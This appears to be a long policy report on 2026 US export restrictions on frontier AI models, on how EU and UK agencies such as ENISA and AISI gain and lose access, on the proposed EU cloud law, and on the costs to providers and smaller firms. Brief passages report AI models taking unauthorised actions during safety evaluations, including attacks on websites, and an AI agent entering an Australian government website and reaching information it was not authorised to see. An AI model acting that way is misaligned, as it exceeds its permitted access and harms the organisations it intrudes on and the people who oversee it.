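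| 4 | No foreign control at all, and control over critical software | 1% | Strongest |

Level 1 is mostly a residency rule, so about 70% of public-sector uses could still depend on a model that the US government can switch off. Anthropic's own service wouldn't currently meet even this level because it stores data in the United States, but Amazon's European version of Fable 5 might.

At level 2, an American provider would have to show that it could withstand foreign interference. William Fry's *EU's data sovereignty response to US AI bans* says this may mean significantly separating its European operations. At level 4, according to Inside Global Tech's *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act in Depth* (2026), the provider must show that nobody outside the EU controls the design, development or maintenance of the software. If officials count a model as software, no American frontier model could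 qualify for level 4, whoever ran it.

Level 3 makes an exception for companies from countries that the Commission approves. An approved country needs an adequacy decision for personal data, an open cloud market and equal access to public contracts. It must also have no measures that could force a provider to disrupt its service, or that would "impede the provision of state-of-the-art technologies". The US letter of 12 June did both, so the United States would seem to fail on the wording alone. If Latombe wins his case, the United States will also lose its adequacy decision. William Fry considers that the CLOUD Act in practice closes level 3 to an American company acting alone, but digital-magazin.de relays a netzpolitik.org report that the proposal leaves American companies a way to qualify. The Commission would decide, and Washington might press it to be generous.

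Governments would have a year after the law takes effect to decide which of their activities need level 2 or above, and up to another 12 months to move those activities to a suitable service. Public bodies could buy outside the system if no adequate alternative existed, if a similar tender in the previous year had attracted no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost too much. The first exemption could matter a lot for frontier AI, because a cyber agency could argue that it has to buy Mythos, an American service, if no recognised service offers anything close to it.

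Critics disagree about whether the proposal is too weak or too strict. Irion and Zuzanna Warso argue in *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026) that the proposal is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help European providers grow. Nolan's *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (2026) quotes the economist Cristina Caffarra calling the wider package "very feeble". The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) notes that some companies and groups, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory. The complaint that it is too weak looks stronger for AI, since most public bodies could keep using American models much as they do now.

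The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must still agree on a text before the proposal can become law. Parliament's two lead negotiators presented a draft report on 11 November. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) notes that the draft is not Parliament's final position. The negotiators want common EU standards and accredited auditors, to stop providers from choosing the country where a label is easiest to get. Committees were due to discuss the draft on 1 December, according to Key4biz's *Cloud e AI, la bozza di relazione congiunta all'Europarlamento*.

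The Commission's version generally does not apply to private companies, but the negotiators would extend the assessments to private operators in critical sectors, including banking. techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs* explains that the rules would apply only to a company's critical activities. The Frankfurt bank would have to decide whether its payment systems needed level 2 or above. If they did, and if scanning their code counted as part of running them, the bank could no longer send that code to Mythos 5 in Virginia.

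## How allied governments obtain access and plan for losing it

The EU's proposed cloud law is still some way from taking effect, and it would let most public bodies keep using American models. Allied governments that want the most capable models now have to get them from American companies, and sometimes need the US government's agreement too. The EU spent months negotiating access to Mythos for its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. Britain started from a stronger position because developers had let its AI Security Institute (AISI) test their models since 2023. In 2026 both found that the US government could quickly interrupt these arrangements.

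### The EU's route to Mythos

Euro-area finance ministers, the European Central Bank and several EU governments asked for access to Mythos Preview soon after Anthropic announced it in April. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic is finally giving the EU access to Mythos*, the model was finding flaws in software that European banks and governments relied on, but no European institution could see the results. Anthropic and the European Commission met four or five times, but the talks stalled.

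LaCasse reports in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, director of the Commission's AI Office, told the European Parliament on 6 May that her office's talks with Anthropic had not produced access to the company's model. Anthropic also declined an invitation to discuss the model's risks with members of the Parliament and ENISA, citing short notice. Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, did not think the matter was urgent and said companies were already successfully using less sophisticated models to patch their own software.

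George Osborne, a former British chancellor who led OpenAI's talks with the Commission, wrote in May to offer an alternative model that could find and exploit vulnerabilities. He said OpenAI had also begun contacting member states. The offer proved useful in June, when US export controls stopped Anthropic from offering Mythos 5 in Europe but didn't cover OpenAI's models.

Commission officials met Anthropic in San Francisco on 29 May. Over the following weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA still couldn't use the Mythos model, though. Pisonero Hernández, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, quotes a source who said the two sides had yet to agree on terms and on a framework for "secure access". Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers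 ENISA access to advanced AI security model* adds that the EU first had to set up a mechanism with suitable security safeguards.

The Commerce Department imposed its ban on 12 June, before they had finished. When the ban ended 18 days later, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 only to approved US organisations. The Commission did not confirm that ENISA was testing the model until 10 September, 93 days after its release.

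ENISA had less trouble getting access to OpenAI's models. *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that the agency already had GPT-5.6-Cyber and had also received GPT-6 Astra. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, Astra reached ENISA within about a week of its release on 3 September. The comparison is a bit unfair to Anthropic, because Astra is a general model and the export ban had interrupted the Mythos talks. Still, having a second supplier gave the EU's defenders a model to use all summer.

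### What is known about ENISA's terms

The public knows little about the terms of access. Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay* reports that ENISA may use Mythos 5 only for defence and didn't get the newer Mythos 5.1. The Next Web points out that neither Anthropic nor the Commission has described the configuration ENISA is testing. This matters because a version with strict safeguards could refuse much of the work a security agency wants to do.

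No public evidence shows that data residency shaped the deal. In June, The Next Web listed data sovereignty among the likely sticking points, but it cited no source and acknowledged that neither side had disclosed them. "Secure access" could equally mean controls on logins and devices or a rule about where prompts go. If Anthropic's usual terms apply, the company or its cloud provider keeps ENISA's prompts for at least 30 days. ENISA presumably asked about this, since it searches government software for flaws, but the answer isn't public.

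It is also unclear whether ENISA can pass its findings to national agencies. ENISA is too small to check the software of 27 countries by itself, so member states will probably want their own access. If they can't have it, they need to know that ENISA can warn them.

The Commission hinted at legal pressure during the talks. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in May that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos "if needed". Under the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, the Commission can now ask for access to a model to evaluate its risks, and can fine a developer or order a model off the EU market.

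The AI Office could use these powers to find out whether Mythos is dangerous, but they don't entitle ENISA or a hospital to use Mythos to repair software. Threatening to ban a model from Europe would also give the EU little leverage, since Europe's complaint is that it can't get the model. The Commission hasn't said whether the prospect of enforcement influenced Anthropic. ENISA's access came through a voluntary programme, so it sets no precedent for compelling a developer to share a model with defenders.

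### The European Blueprint for structured access

The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), document COM(2026) 577, came out on 7 July, a week after Washington lifted the ban. In it, the Commission accepts that developers may have good safety reasons for limiting access, but complains that they often don't explain who qualifies or how to apply. It promised a "European Blueprint for structured access", to be written with ENISA by the end of 2026. The Blueprint should include:

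- criteria for different types of organisation (EU institutions, national authorities, operators of critical infrastructure, security companies and researchers) and a way to identify those that qualify;
- security conditions, so that admitting an organisation doesn't create undue risk;
- a simpler process for giving eligible organisations access, with developers telling the EU early about planned programmes and organisations sharing what they learn from a model;
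- contingency measures in case a developer or a foreign government restricts or withdraws a model.

The Commission will also look at whether EU funds could help countries buy access together. Joint procurement could help a small country that has little bargaining power with Anthropic or OpenAI. It would help less if the developer refuses to sell access or the US government blocks the sale.

The Blueprint will be guidance and won't create new obligations for developers, so early notice depends on their willingness to give it. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters that no new legislation would accompany the plan, according to The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems*.

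AI developers might have reasons to rely on European criteria when granting access. If a Portuguese water company applies to Anthropic today, Anthropic has to work out whether the company is genuine, how important its systems are and whether it can keep its login details safe. Anthropic could do less of this work if ENISA or the Portuguese authorities had already checked the company against published criteria. The Commission also presents the Blueprint as a source of safety measures that would support the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, which Anthropic has signed. But even a company that met every European criterion could lose access because of a US government decision.

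The Blueprint had not been published by early December 2026. The "blueprint" that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen received on 30 November is a different document, about using AI in industry. IO+'s *Europe must accelerate to catch up in AI* (2026) describes that document's ten proposals, which cover areas such as healthcare and manufacturing.

The action plan's description of the access Blueprint contains no condition on where data or models must be located. The security criteria could eventually include one, but the Commission explains them in terms of misuse. The plan comes closer to residency where the Commission says it will aim to provide computing power in the EU's publicly supported AI Factories, so that organisations can run frontier models for cyber defence on "sovereign compute". That would suit open-weight models well, but running Mythos there would require Anthropic to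 put a copy of the model's weights on those machines.

### What a contingency plan would need

The contingency measures could be the most useful part of the Blueprint, but the Commission has said little about what they would involve. Judging by June's ban, a security agency that loses its model overnight needs another that it has already tested on the same work, its own copies of any reports of unfixed flaws, and engineers who can continue fixing those flaws without the model.

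The right replacement depends on which models are cut off. OpenAI's model was a good backup in June because the export controls named only two Anthropic models. It would have been useless if the Commerce Department had restricted every American model with strong hacking skills. For that case, Europe needs a weaker model that already runs on machines it controls. Governments could keep one ready for urgent defensive work and continue to use American models the rest of the time.

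ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre planned to have a secure testing platform ready by the end of 2026. Organisations could use it to compare replacement models in simulated versions of their systems. However, participants must bring their own access keys and pay their own costs, so the platform won't help an organisation that can't get access to a model.

### Britain's AI Security Institute

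Britain's main claim to early access is the testing it can offer developers. AISI tests models before and after release to see whether they could help with cyberattacks or other serious harm. *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament (Narayan, 2025), describes this work as voluntary and puts the number of models tested at more than 30 in about two years. *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek news report by Reporter.gr on AISI's dispute with Washington, puts the institute's annual budget at about £66 million.

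A minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that AISI had both Mythos and Fable before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The export ban was then four days old. Digital Watch's *Anthropic AI restrictions reignite debate over AI sovereignty* reports that the ban also affected AISI and other partners in the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. If so, Commerce had cut off one of the few organisations outside the United States that could have told it how serious the reported flaw in Fable 5 was.

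On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch. British officials feared that American companies were turning protectionist. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear nobody outside the United States had the model, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*.

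Later that month, Politico reported that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to give AISI their newest models until US agencies had tested them. According to Mint, a senior US official said the government wanted to review the models and secure American systems before sharing the models with partners. He called this "our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg.

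AISI had nevertheless tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September, two days after Mythos 5.1 came out. The table shows what ENISA and AISI received.

| Model | Release in 2026 | ENISA | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 9 June, to approved users | Testing it by 10 September | Had early access to Mythos, reportedly lost in June |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September, to a set of US organisations | Did not have it on 10 September | Did not get it before release |
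| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Got it within about a week | Tested it before release |

The official's explanation doesn't fully account for this difference. OpenAI could have let US agencies test Astra first and still given it to AISI before the public release. But Anthropic had already released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations, so any US review that had to come first was presumably over. Anthropic said it was working with the government to extend access to foreign partners, which suggests foreign access needed further approval.

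Officials may have worried more about a restricted model with fewer safeguards than about Astra. Anthropic may also have been more cautious than OpenAI because the government had already shut down two of its models. Neither company has publicly explained the difference.

The White House reversed its policy in October. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* credits lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Narayan confirmed on 12 October that AISI was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In the speech, quoted in The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, he said Britain had worked with the US government and developers to "retain" access, including at a meeting hosted by the King in Scotland.

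Narayan didn't list all the models, so it is unclear whether AISI also got Mythos 5.1. He was careful about how long the arrangement would last, saying that a country that relies on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (The Indian Express, *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*).

### Testing a model and using it

AISI's access doesn't give other British organisations the right to use a model. The institute can warn ministers about a dangerous capability and help developers improve their safeguards, but a water company still has to apply to Anthropic or OpenAI. The British government has made some use of frontier AI itself. Narayan said two pilots had helped find more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in government systems, and that the government's monitoring service had cut the average repair time from 50 days to eight.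 The faster repairs may matter more, because a flaw remains dangerous until someone fixes it.

The difference also affects what Britain loses when a developer withholds a model from AISI. If the model is about to go on general sale, British companies will be able to use it within days, but AISI loses the chance to find problems while the developer can still correct them. If the model is a restricted one like Mythos 5.1, Britain may lose both early warning of problems and the use of the model.

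Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, complained that Narayan's October announcement contained "no new regulatory power" and placed no obligation on AI developers (quoted in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*). Yet Britain got access to Mythos and Astra before the EU did, which suggests that technical expertise has so far helped governments get access more than legal powers have. A developer gets useful safety tests from AISI, whereas a regulator's evaluation may lead to a fine. The EU seems to have noticed this, since it plans to set up its own model-evaluation capacity in 2027.

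### Other allies

Canada, Australia and New Zealand belong to the Five Eyes and share some of America's most sensitive intelligence, but this reportedly didn't protect their access in June.

Australia's experience also shows that a model can harm a country whether or not that country has had a chance to test it. In September, the Australian government disclosed that an AI agent had got into one of its websites. Narayan said the agent was OpenAI's and had accessed information it wasn't authorised to see. An ally could therefore argue that it needs early warning about American models even if it never plans to use them.

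France and Germany have started to reduce their dependence in intelligence work, where a cut-off would be especially serious. France's domestic intelligence agency announced in June that it would replace Palantir, an American data-analysis company, with the French company ChapsVision. Germany's domestic intelligence agency has made a similar change, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*. But a data-analysis system is much easier to replace than a frontier model, so these decisions are better evidence of what the two governments want than of their ability to manage without American AI.

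### Negotiating for access

Negotiation is the fastest way to get the best models. ENISA got access to Astra in about a week, and AISI has often had access to models before anyone could buy them. But neither Britain nor the EU has a published promise from the US government that this access will continue.

The German Marshall Fund points out that Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea play crucial roles in making AI chips and the machines that produce them. Washington needs their help to enforce its controls on China, so they could ask for reliable access to models in return. But threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment would be expensive for them too and could start a much wider trade dispute.

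The German Marshall Fund recommends a transatlantic working group where governments could settle disputes over frontier AI before one government acts. AI companies seem to want something similar. At the June G7 summit, where leaders discussed the "trusted partners" idea, the heads of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI called for an American-led coalition with common rules on access. A working group wouldn't stop the Commerce Department from sending another letter, but allies might learn of the letter before it took effect.

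### Building at home

A European or British frontier model would give those governments the most control, but the Commission estimates that Europe needs to invest hundreds of billions of euros, most of it from private investors. The Record compares this with two of the programmes in the action plan, which provide €200 million for research into AI and cybersecurity and €100 million for young companies in strategic defence technology. Together they come to about $342 million, roughly what Meta expected to spend each day in 2026 on all capital investment, which covers much more than training models.

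The Commission has since proposed a Sovereign Tech Equity Fund to attract more private money, according to StartupCafe's *UE analizează simplificarea normelor AI și alte propuneri*. Britain is investing £1.1 billion in AI hardware and £500 million in British AI companies. These sums could support good specialist companies, but they don't look large enough to produce a rival to Mythos.

The University of Surrey white paper *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) treats the possible withdrawal of American models as a threat to Britain's critical infrastructure, and warns that sovereign control of AI is a complex problem. One complication is that a British-built model would probably still run on American-designed chips. The model would keep working after an order to switch off Fable 5, but its developer could struggle to train a successor if Washington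 also restricted chips.

Building the tools around a model is more realistic for Europe than building a frontier model. The Commission plans a competition to develop AI that helps security teams repair flaws, and a scheme that matches important open-source projects with sponsors who can provide staff or AI tools. Repair is already the bottleneck, as Anthropic's backlog of unfixed open-source flaws shows, so these programs could do a lot of good even if Europe never catches up on models.

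### Using open-weight models

Open-weight models are a cheaper way to gain independence, since a government can keep using its copy whatever the US government decides. The Commission encourages organisations to start using the AI they already have, including open models, to look for flaws. De Vries's evidence about less sophisticated models supports this advice.

Many of the strongest open-weight models come from China. The German Marshall Fund cites reports that the best Chinese models can do most of what Fable 5 does, though not what Mythos 5 does. Running a Chinese model on a disconnected machine avoids sending data to China, but a cautious agency would still test it for hidden behaviour and have people check its findings. Europe and Britain are supporting open models of their own. The Commission has awarded time on European supercomputers to a consortium to build an open model that works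 in all 24 official EU languages, and Computer Weekly's *Government aims to make UK top spot for open source AI* reports that Britain will fund computing for open-source developers.

The main drawback of open-weight models is that attackers can download them too. Open weights therefore protect a government against losing access but give it no head start, so they are a good backup for ENISA but a poor substitute for early access to Mythos. A sensible allied government would use all three approaches, putting most of its near-term effort into negotiation and keeping a tested open-weight model ready in case negotiation fails. The German Marshall Fund expects something like this in Europe, with home-grown systems gradually taking over national security data while businesses keep using American technology.

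### Whether American agencies should go first

Washington's case for testing models first is reasonable. American agencies want the same kind of head start that Anthropic gives its Glasswing partners, and each extra organisation with access increases the risk of a leak. Foreign testing also carries risks. In August, AISI disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unauthorised actions during its evaluations, including attacks on websites. But American companies have had similar accidents in their own tests, so the better remedy is to make testing safer in every country.

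Allies also benefit somewhat when Americans get access first, because a fix for a flaw in Windows protects a hospital in Lyon too. But American agencies have little reason to examine software that only French hospitals use.

Securing systems can also conflict somewhat with attacking them. Chatham House cites reports that Anthropic engineers help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. An agency that breaks into foreign systems may want some flaws to stay unfixed. Allies can't easily tell whether a delay gives American defenders time to repair flaws or American hackers time to exploit them.

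In July, before the dispute over AISI, Chatham House argued that shutting out allies and foreign safety institutes doesn't prepare the United States for an international emergency, such as a financial crash involving AI, and leaves everyone with less evidence about what the models can do. It also warned that a "trusted partners" scheme limited to certain countries would increase fears of a gap in cyber defence between countries with access and those without.

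Nobody has measured that gap, and for the EU it was probably smaller than those arguing over Mythos implied. ENISA had OpenAI's specialist models, and from July anyone in Europe could use Fable 5. The gap is likely much wider for countries that have no agreement with any developer and few engineers to make repairs. Even in the EU, though, an agency that had received Mythos 5 in June could have found and fixed many flaws in the three months to September.

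The need to secure American systems therefore justifies only a short delay. Executive Order 14409 already gives the US government up to 30 days with a model before other partners receive it. Washington could promise allied cyber agencies access at the end of that period, unless it had a specific reason to refuse one of them. AISI could start sooner, alongside the American testers, because evaluating a model in a secure laboratory doesn't reduce the time US agencies have to repair their own systems.

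## Effects on large providers, smaller developers and firms left off the list

Allied governments can negotiate with Washington over access, but most companies have to plan around release dates and customer lists that others choose. The effect on a company depends on whether it sells a restricted model, competes with one, or builds products on one.

### What large providers lose

OpenAI and Anthropic both lost selling time in 2026. Sam Altman called the limited launch of GPT-5.6 "bad news" when he announced it and said OpenAI had been planning an open launch that day, according to the Center for American Progress. Most customers waited another 13 days. Anthropic's Fable 5 was unavailable for almost three weeks just after its launch. Such delays are expensive because AI companies pay for much of their computing in advance. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, a summary of the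 prospectus Anthropic issued before going public, says Anthropic's revenue depends mostly on how much customers use its models, while many of its infrastructure costs are fixed.

Neither company's lost revenue has been made public, but Anthropic's accounts suggest that its loss was small compared with its growth. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the second quarter. These figures imply about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second, so revenue more than doubled in the quarter that included the ban. Anthropic's older models stayed on sale throughout, which must have helped.

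Anthropic warns in its prospectus that similar government actions could happen again and cause "significant reputational harm", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). Companies include such warnings partly to protect themselves from investor lawsuits, so this one isn't evidence that customers have left. During the ban, the forecasting company FutureSearch's pessimistic forecast for Anthropic's value 90 days after the share sale was about $627 billion. That forecast recovered to around $720 billion after the ban ended, while the middle forecast stayed near $1.1 trillion. These figures come from a financial model, but they are consistent with Anthropic selling its shares in November without a long delay.

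Anthropic's own rule on keeping customers' prompts for 30 days may have done more commercial damage than the ban. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known AI benchmark, refused to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because the rule would have exposed its private questions. Mowshowitz's list of possible reasons for Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter includes the rule, unpopular models and strong competition from OpenAI, but not the ban. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Reportedly Rolls Back Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic told CNBC it had spent hundreds of hours working with customers on an alternative. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that an early version of this alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, began reaching business customers in late November. This is good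 evidence that retention was a commercial problem, but it doesn't show how much revenue Anthropic lost.

### Checking customers and serving regions

If the government imposed another ban like June's, Anthropic would need a way to check nationality to keep serving Americans. Its customer verification varies by access channel, according to its prospectus, so it would have to get companies that build Claude into their own apps to run the same checks.

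There seems to be no public estimate of what such checks would cost. Large providers can at least spread the cost across many customers. Anthropic, for example, had more than 11,900 customers that each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 2026.

Regional service costs more because a provider needs a copy of the model and enough computers in each region. Anthropic depends on cloud companies for this, and warns in its prospectus that the major ones also sell competing models and could favour their own. If Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) is right in predicting that different countries will get different versions of the same American model, providers would also have to test and support several versions. Nobody has announced such a system.

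### Losing control of the customer list

Early access is useful for sales as well as security. CNBC's report, reposted as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, noted that the companies had often included major enterprise customers in their early programmes. If officials choose the partners instead, a provider may have to make its best customer wait while that customer's competitor gets access. This is a reasonable inference from how the GPT-5.6 release worked, but outsiders can't check whether it happened because OpenAI didn't name the roughly 20 companies it admitted first.

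A provider's own trusted status is also open to dispute. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and, according to Fortune (2026), moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off the company's models.

### What large providers may gain

A government review gives a provider some political cover if an approved partner misuses a model, because officials had agreed to the partner. OpenAI has not made this argument publicly, but it does want a more predictable review. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) quotes OpenAI's statement that it was working with the administration on "a repeatable process for future model releases". A company that helps design the process can make sure it suits companies like itself.

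Large companies have had more chances to do this. Engadget's *Google, Microsoft and xAI agree to provide US government with early AI model access* reported in May that those three companies would give the Commerce Department's testing centre their new models, with safeguards reduced or switched off. In September, Stan called the secret review framework an advantage for incumbents because the big companies had read it and most open-source developers had not. Size alone didn't decide who saw the rules, though, since some smaller companies attended the August White House meeting.

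The review is less clearly a barrier to new competitors. A company has to build a frontier model before the review can delay it, and a 30-day review costs very little compared with the $8.95 billion Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. The secrecy probably matters more for a company that is close to the frontier and trying to set a launch date, because an incumbent that has been through the review knows roughly what officials will ask for.

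Large providers also need foreign customers to pay for their next models, and according to Chicago Policy Review, this limits how far Washington can restrict sales. An extra obstacle for American rivals would not make up for losing those customers. On balance, OpenAI and Anthropic probably lose from unpredictable restrictions and might gain a little from predictable ones.

### Smaller model developers

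Smaller developers seem to escape the review for now. It exempts open-weight models, and Dahlkamp and colleagues reported that it would focus on the top products of American developers. That would exclude Cohere, a Canadian company that sells models to businesses and governments, and Mistral, a French company that European politicians often hope will compete with OpenAI. Jonas Geiping, a researcher at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen, says Mistral has "fallen far behind" over the past two years, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. If he is right, Mistral's models may be too weak to qualify even if the review covered foreign developers.

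This exemption saves them work, but they can't plan around it very confidently because they can't read it. A company that releases some models as open weights and keeps its strongest one private may not know whether that model is covered. If it is, a 30-day wait could be serious for a company with one important product and only a few months' cash. Nobody has reported a small developer in this position, so the burden is still hypothetical.

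Developers of Chinese open-weight models could face sanctions even if they are exempt from the pre-release review. In August, Financial Express' *Explained* reported that the White House was considering measures against them after the success of Kimi K3, a cheap and capable model from Moonshot AI. Officials had accused Chinese companies of stealing intellectual property and suggested that sanctions were possible.

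### Whether the ban sent them customers

Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, told Bloomberg that after the US blocked Anthropic's latest models, the company received a "huge number of inbounds" from businesses looking for other suppliers, and many from governments worried about access (reported in BetaKit's *Cohere sees "huge" inbound after the US blocks Anthropic's latest models*). She told the German newspaper Handelsblatt that the phone never stopped ringing and the sales pipeline was full (relayed in *Anthropic-Sperre treibt Nachfrage nach KI außerhalb der USA* (2026)). Augure, another Toronto AI company, also reported a large increase in enquiries.

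The interest is plausible, because Cohere can install its models on a customer's own machines, where Anthropic's dispute with the Commerce Department wouldn't affect them. But neither company gave figures, and both had an obvious reason to publicise the calls. The crisis ended within three weeks, so the enquiries could easily have come to nothing.

Nolan reported in June that Mistral was also in talks with investors to raise $3.5 billion at a valuation of $23.2 billion. Her article came out only four days after the ban began, so the talks may well have started before the ban.

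No public data shows whether demand shifted after June 2026. Anthropic's customers were spending about nine times as much in September as the same group had a year earlier, even after counting those that left or cut back. That makes it unlikely that many customers left, but the worldwide total could hide losses in Europe or Canada. Detecting a shift would require comparing contracts or spending by country before and after the ban.

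They would also have to separate the effect of the ban from the effect of price. Ten days before the ban, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) described business customers worried about their AI bills, including one that had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. The head of the technology company Mill said some open models were equally good "without the price tag". A company that moved to an open model in July might have done so only to save money.

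European businesses don't seem to have rushed to buy from local suppliers. Raconteur's *Despite Fable 5 warning, European firms resist AI sovereignty* quotes Francesca Musiani, a researcher at France's national research centre, who says most of them still put productivity and performance ahead of full sovereignty. Thales and Telefónica both signed agreements with an American cloud company in May. Those deals came before the ban, so they only show what European companies wanted beforehand.

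The longer-term effect could be larger. A.J. Bhadelia, who runs Cohere's government affairs, told Axios that governments would work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't". Cohere would benefit from this, but the European Commission is planning roughly the same thing. Open-weight developers could also gain if they keep publishing their models. Matthias Hein of the University of Tübingen thinks Europe shouldn't count on commercial companies to do so, and wants it to have several providers of its own.

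### Firms that build on other companies' models

Many software companies don't train models but pay for access to Claude or GPT and build something on top, such as a tool that reviews contracts or tests code. The clearest harm to these companies in June was losing a product they already used. According to Nolan, the British MP Al Carns said that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had suddenly lost Fable 5. The loss of access is certain, since Anthropic withdrew the model from everyone, but there is much less evidence that it caused damage. IO+'s *Are we really going to miss Mythos and Fable?* (2026) judged the immediate economic impact limited, because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and probably no European company had built its whole business around it.

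That was partly luck. If the Commerce Department had ordered the withdrawal of a model that companies had used for a year, those companies would have had to rewrite prompts, repeat tests and perhaps explain the change to their own customers. Keeping a second model ready costs more than maintaining one, and a small company has fewer engineers to do the work.

Late access can also be a problem. A company that sells security software could lose a contract to a competitor that got the better model first. In the GPT-5.6 release, the competitor's lead would have lasted only 13 days. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic chose the first partners in April and didn't open its three-tier application scheme until October, so the lead could have lasted about six months. The difference in access is well documented, but no company appears to have named a contract it lost as a result. Representative Lori Trahan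 complained that the administration was deciding "company by company" who got GPT-5.6, according to Gorge News Center's *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026). She was criticizing the lack of law and oversight, and didn't identify a company that had been harmed.

AI and cloud companies are competing for startups because they expect some of them to become large customers. They offer free usage, engineers' help and sometimes early access to new models, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Inc. Russia. Anthropic raised its free allowance for companies in the Y Combinator startup programme from $30,000 to $500,000. Officials choosing partners to protect critical infrastructure don't have this commercial incentive, so startups could be worse off under a government list than under one drawn up by providers.

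Small companies' strongest public objection was to losing cheap models. In August, nearly 200 startups, investors and technology companies signed a letter asking the White House not to restrict Chinese open-weight models. The letter came from the Little Tech Association, a new trade group whose members include Y Combinator. Suhail Doshi, founder of the AI company Particle, predicted that "hundreds of companies" would "instantly die" under a ban and that the rest would have to pay Anthropic.

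Doshi's estimate is a prediction from someone with a stake in the outcome, and many of those companies could presumably switch to an American open-weight model, though perhaps a weaker one. But the letter is decent evidence that small companies see open models as protection against high prices and exclusion from access lists. If the government restricted Chinese open models, being left off a list for the best American models would matter more.

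### How a fixed cost falls on small and large firms

Even a company that could get approval might decide that it isn't worth the expense. In a hypothetical example, two firms want to use a restricted model, one with annual revenue of $2 million and the other with $2 billion. Each spends $100,000 a year on legal advice, identity checks, secure devices and record-keeping, and 10% of its revenue on AI models. Both also pay a surcharge of 10%, a typical rate, to have their requests processed in a chosen region.

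| Annual cost | Firm earning $2 million | Firm earning $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compliance cost | $100,000 (5% of revenue) | $100,000 (0.005%) |
| Spending on models before the surcharge | $200,000 | $200 million |
| Regional surcharge | $20,000 (1%) | $20 million (1%) |
| Compliance and surcharge together | $120,000 (6%) | $20.1 million (1.005%) |

As a share of revenue, the fixed cost is a thousand times larger for the small firm than for the large one, while the surcharge is the same for both. A small firm with a 5% profit margin would lose its whole profit to compliance before paying anything for residency.

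The example somewhat understates the compliance cost for the large firm, which would have more staff to check and more software to search for connections to the model. But even if that cost were twenty times higher, at $2 million, it would be only 0.1% of the firm's revenue.

Much of the work is finding out what data and tools the company already has. In a survey by Veeam, which sells data-protection software, only 30% of chief executives had a clear view of where their organisation's data came from and what it contained, according to Raconteur. Companies without that view might struggle to identify which of their tools send data to a restricted model. Large companies often have older and messier systems, so this is one job that could be easier for a small firm.

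Free usage from a provider could cover the small firm's model bill and perhaps the surcharge, but not a lawyer or secure laptops, which are the larger problem in this example.

### Remedies

Publishing the approval criteria would be the cheapest improvement. The small firm in the example could see whether it had any chance of approval before it spent $100,000. But criteria that required expensive audits could still exclude most small firms.

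The White House has not published a way for companies to apply to become trusted partners. An application form and a deadline for decisions would reduce the advantage of firms that already have a good relationship with the developer. The application process should accept different kinds of evidence from small firms, as Anthropic's Red Team tier does.

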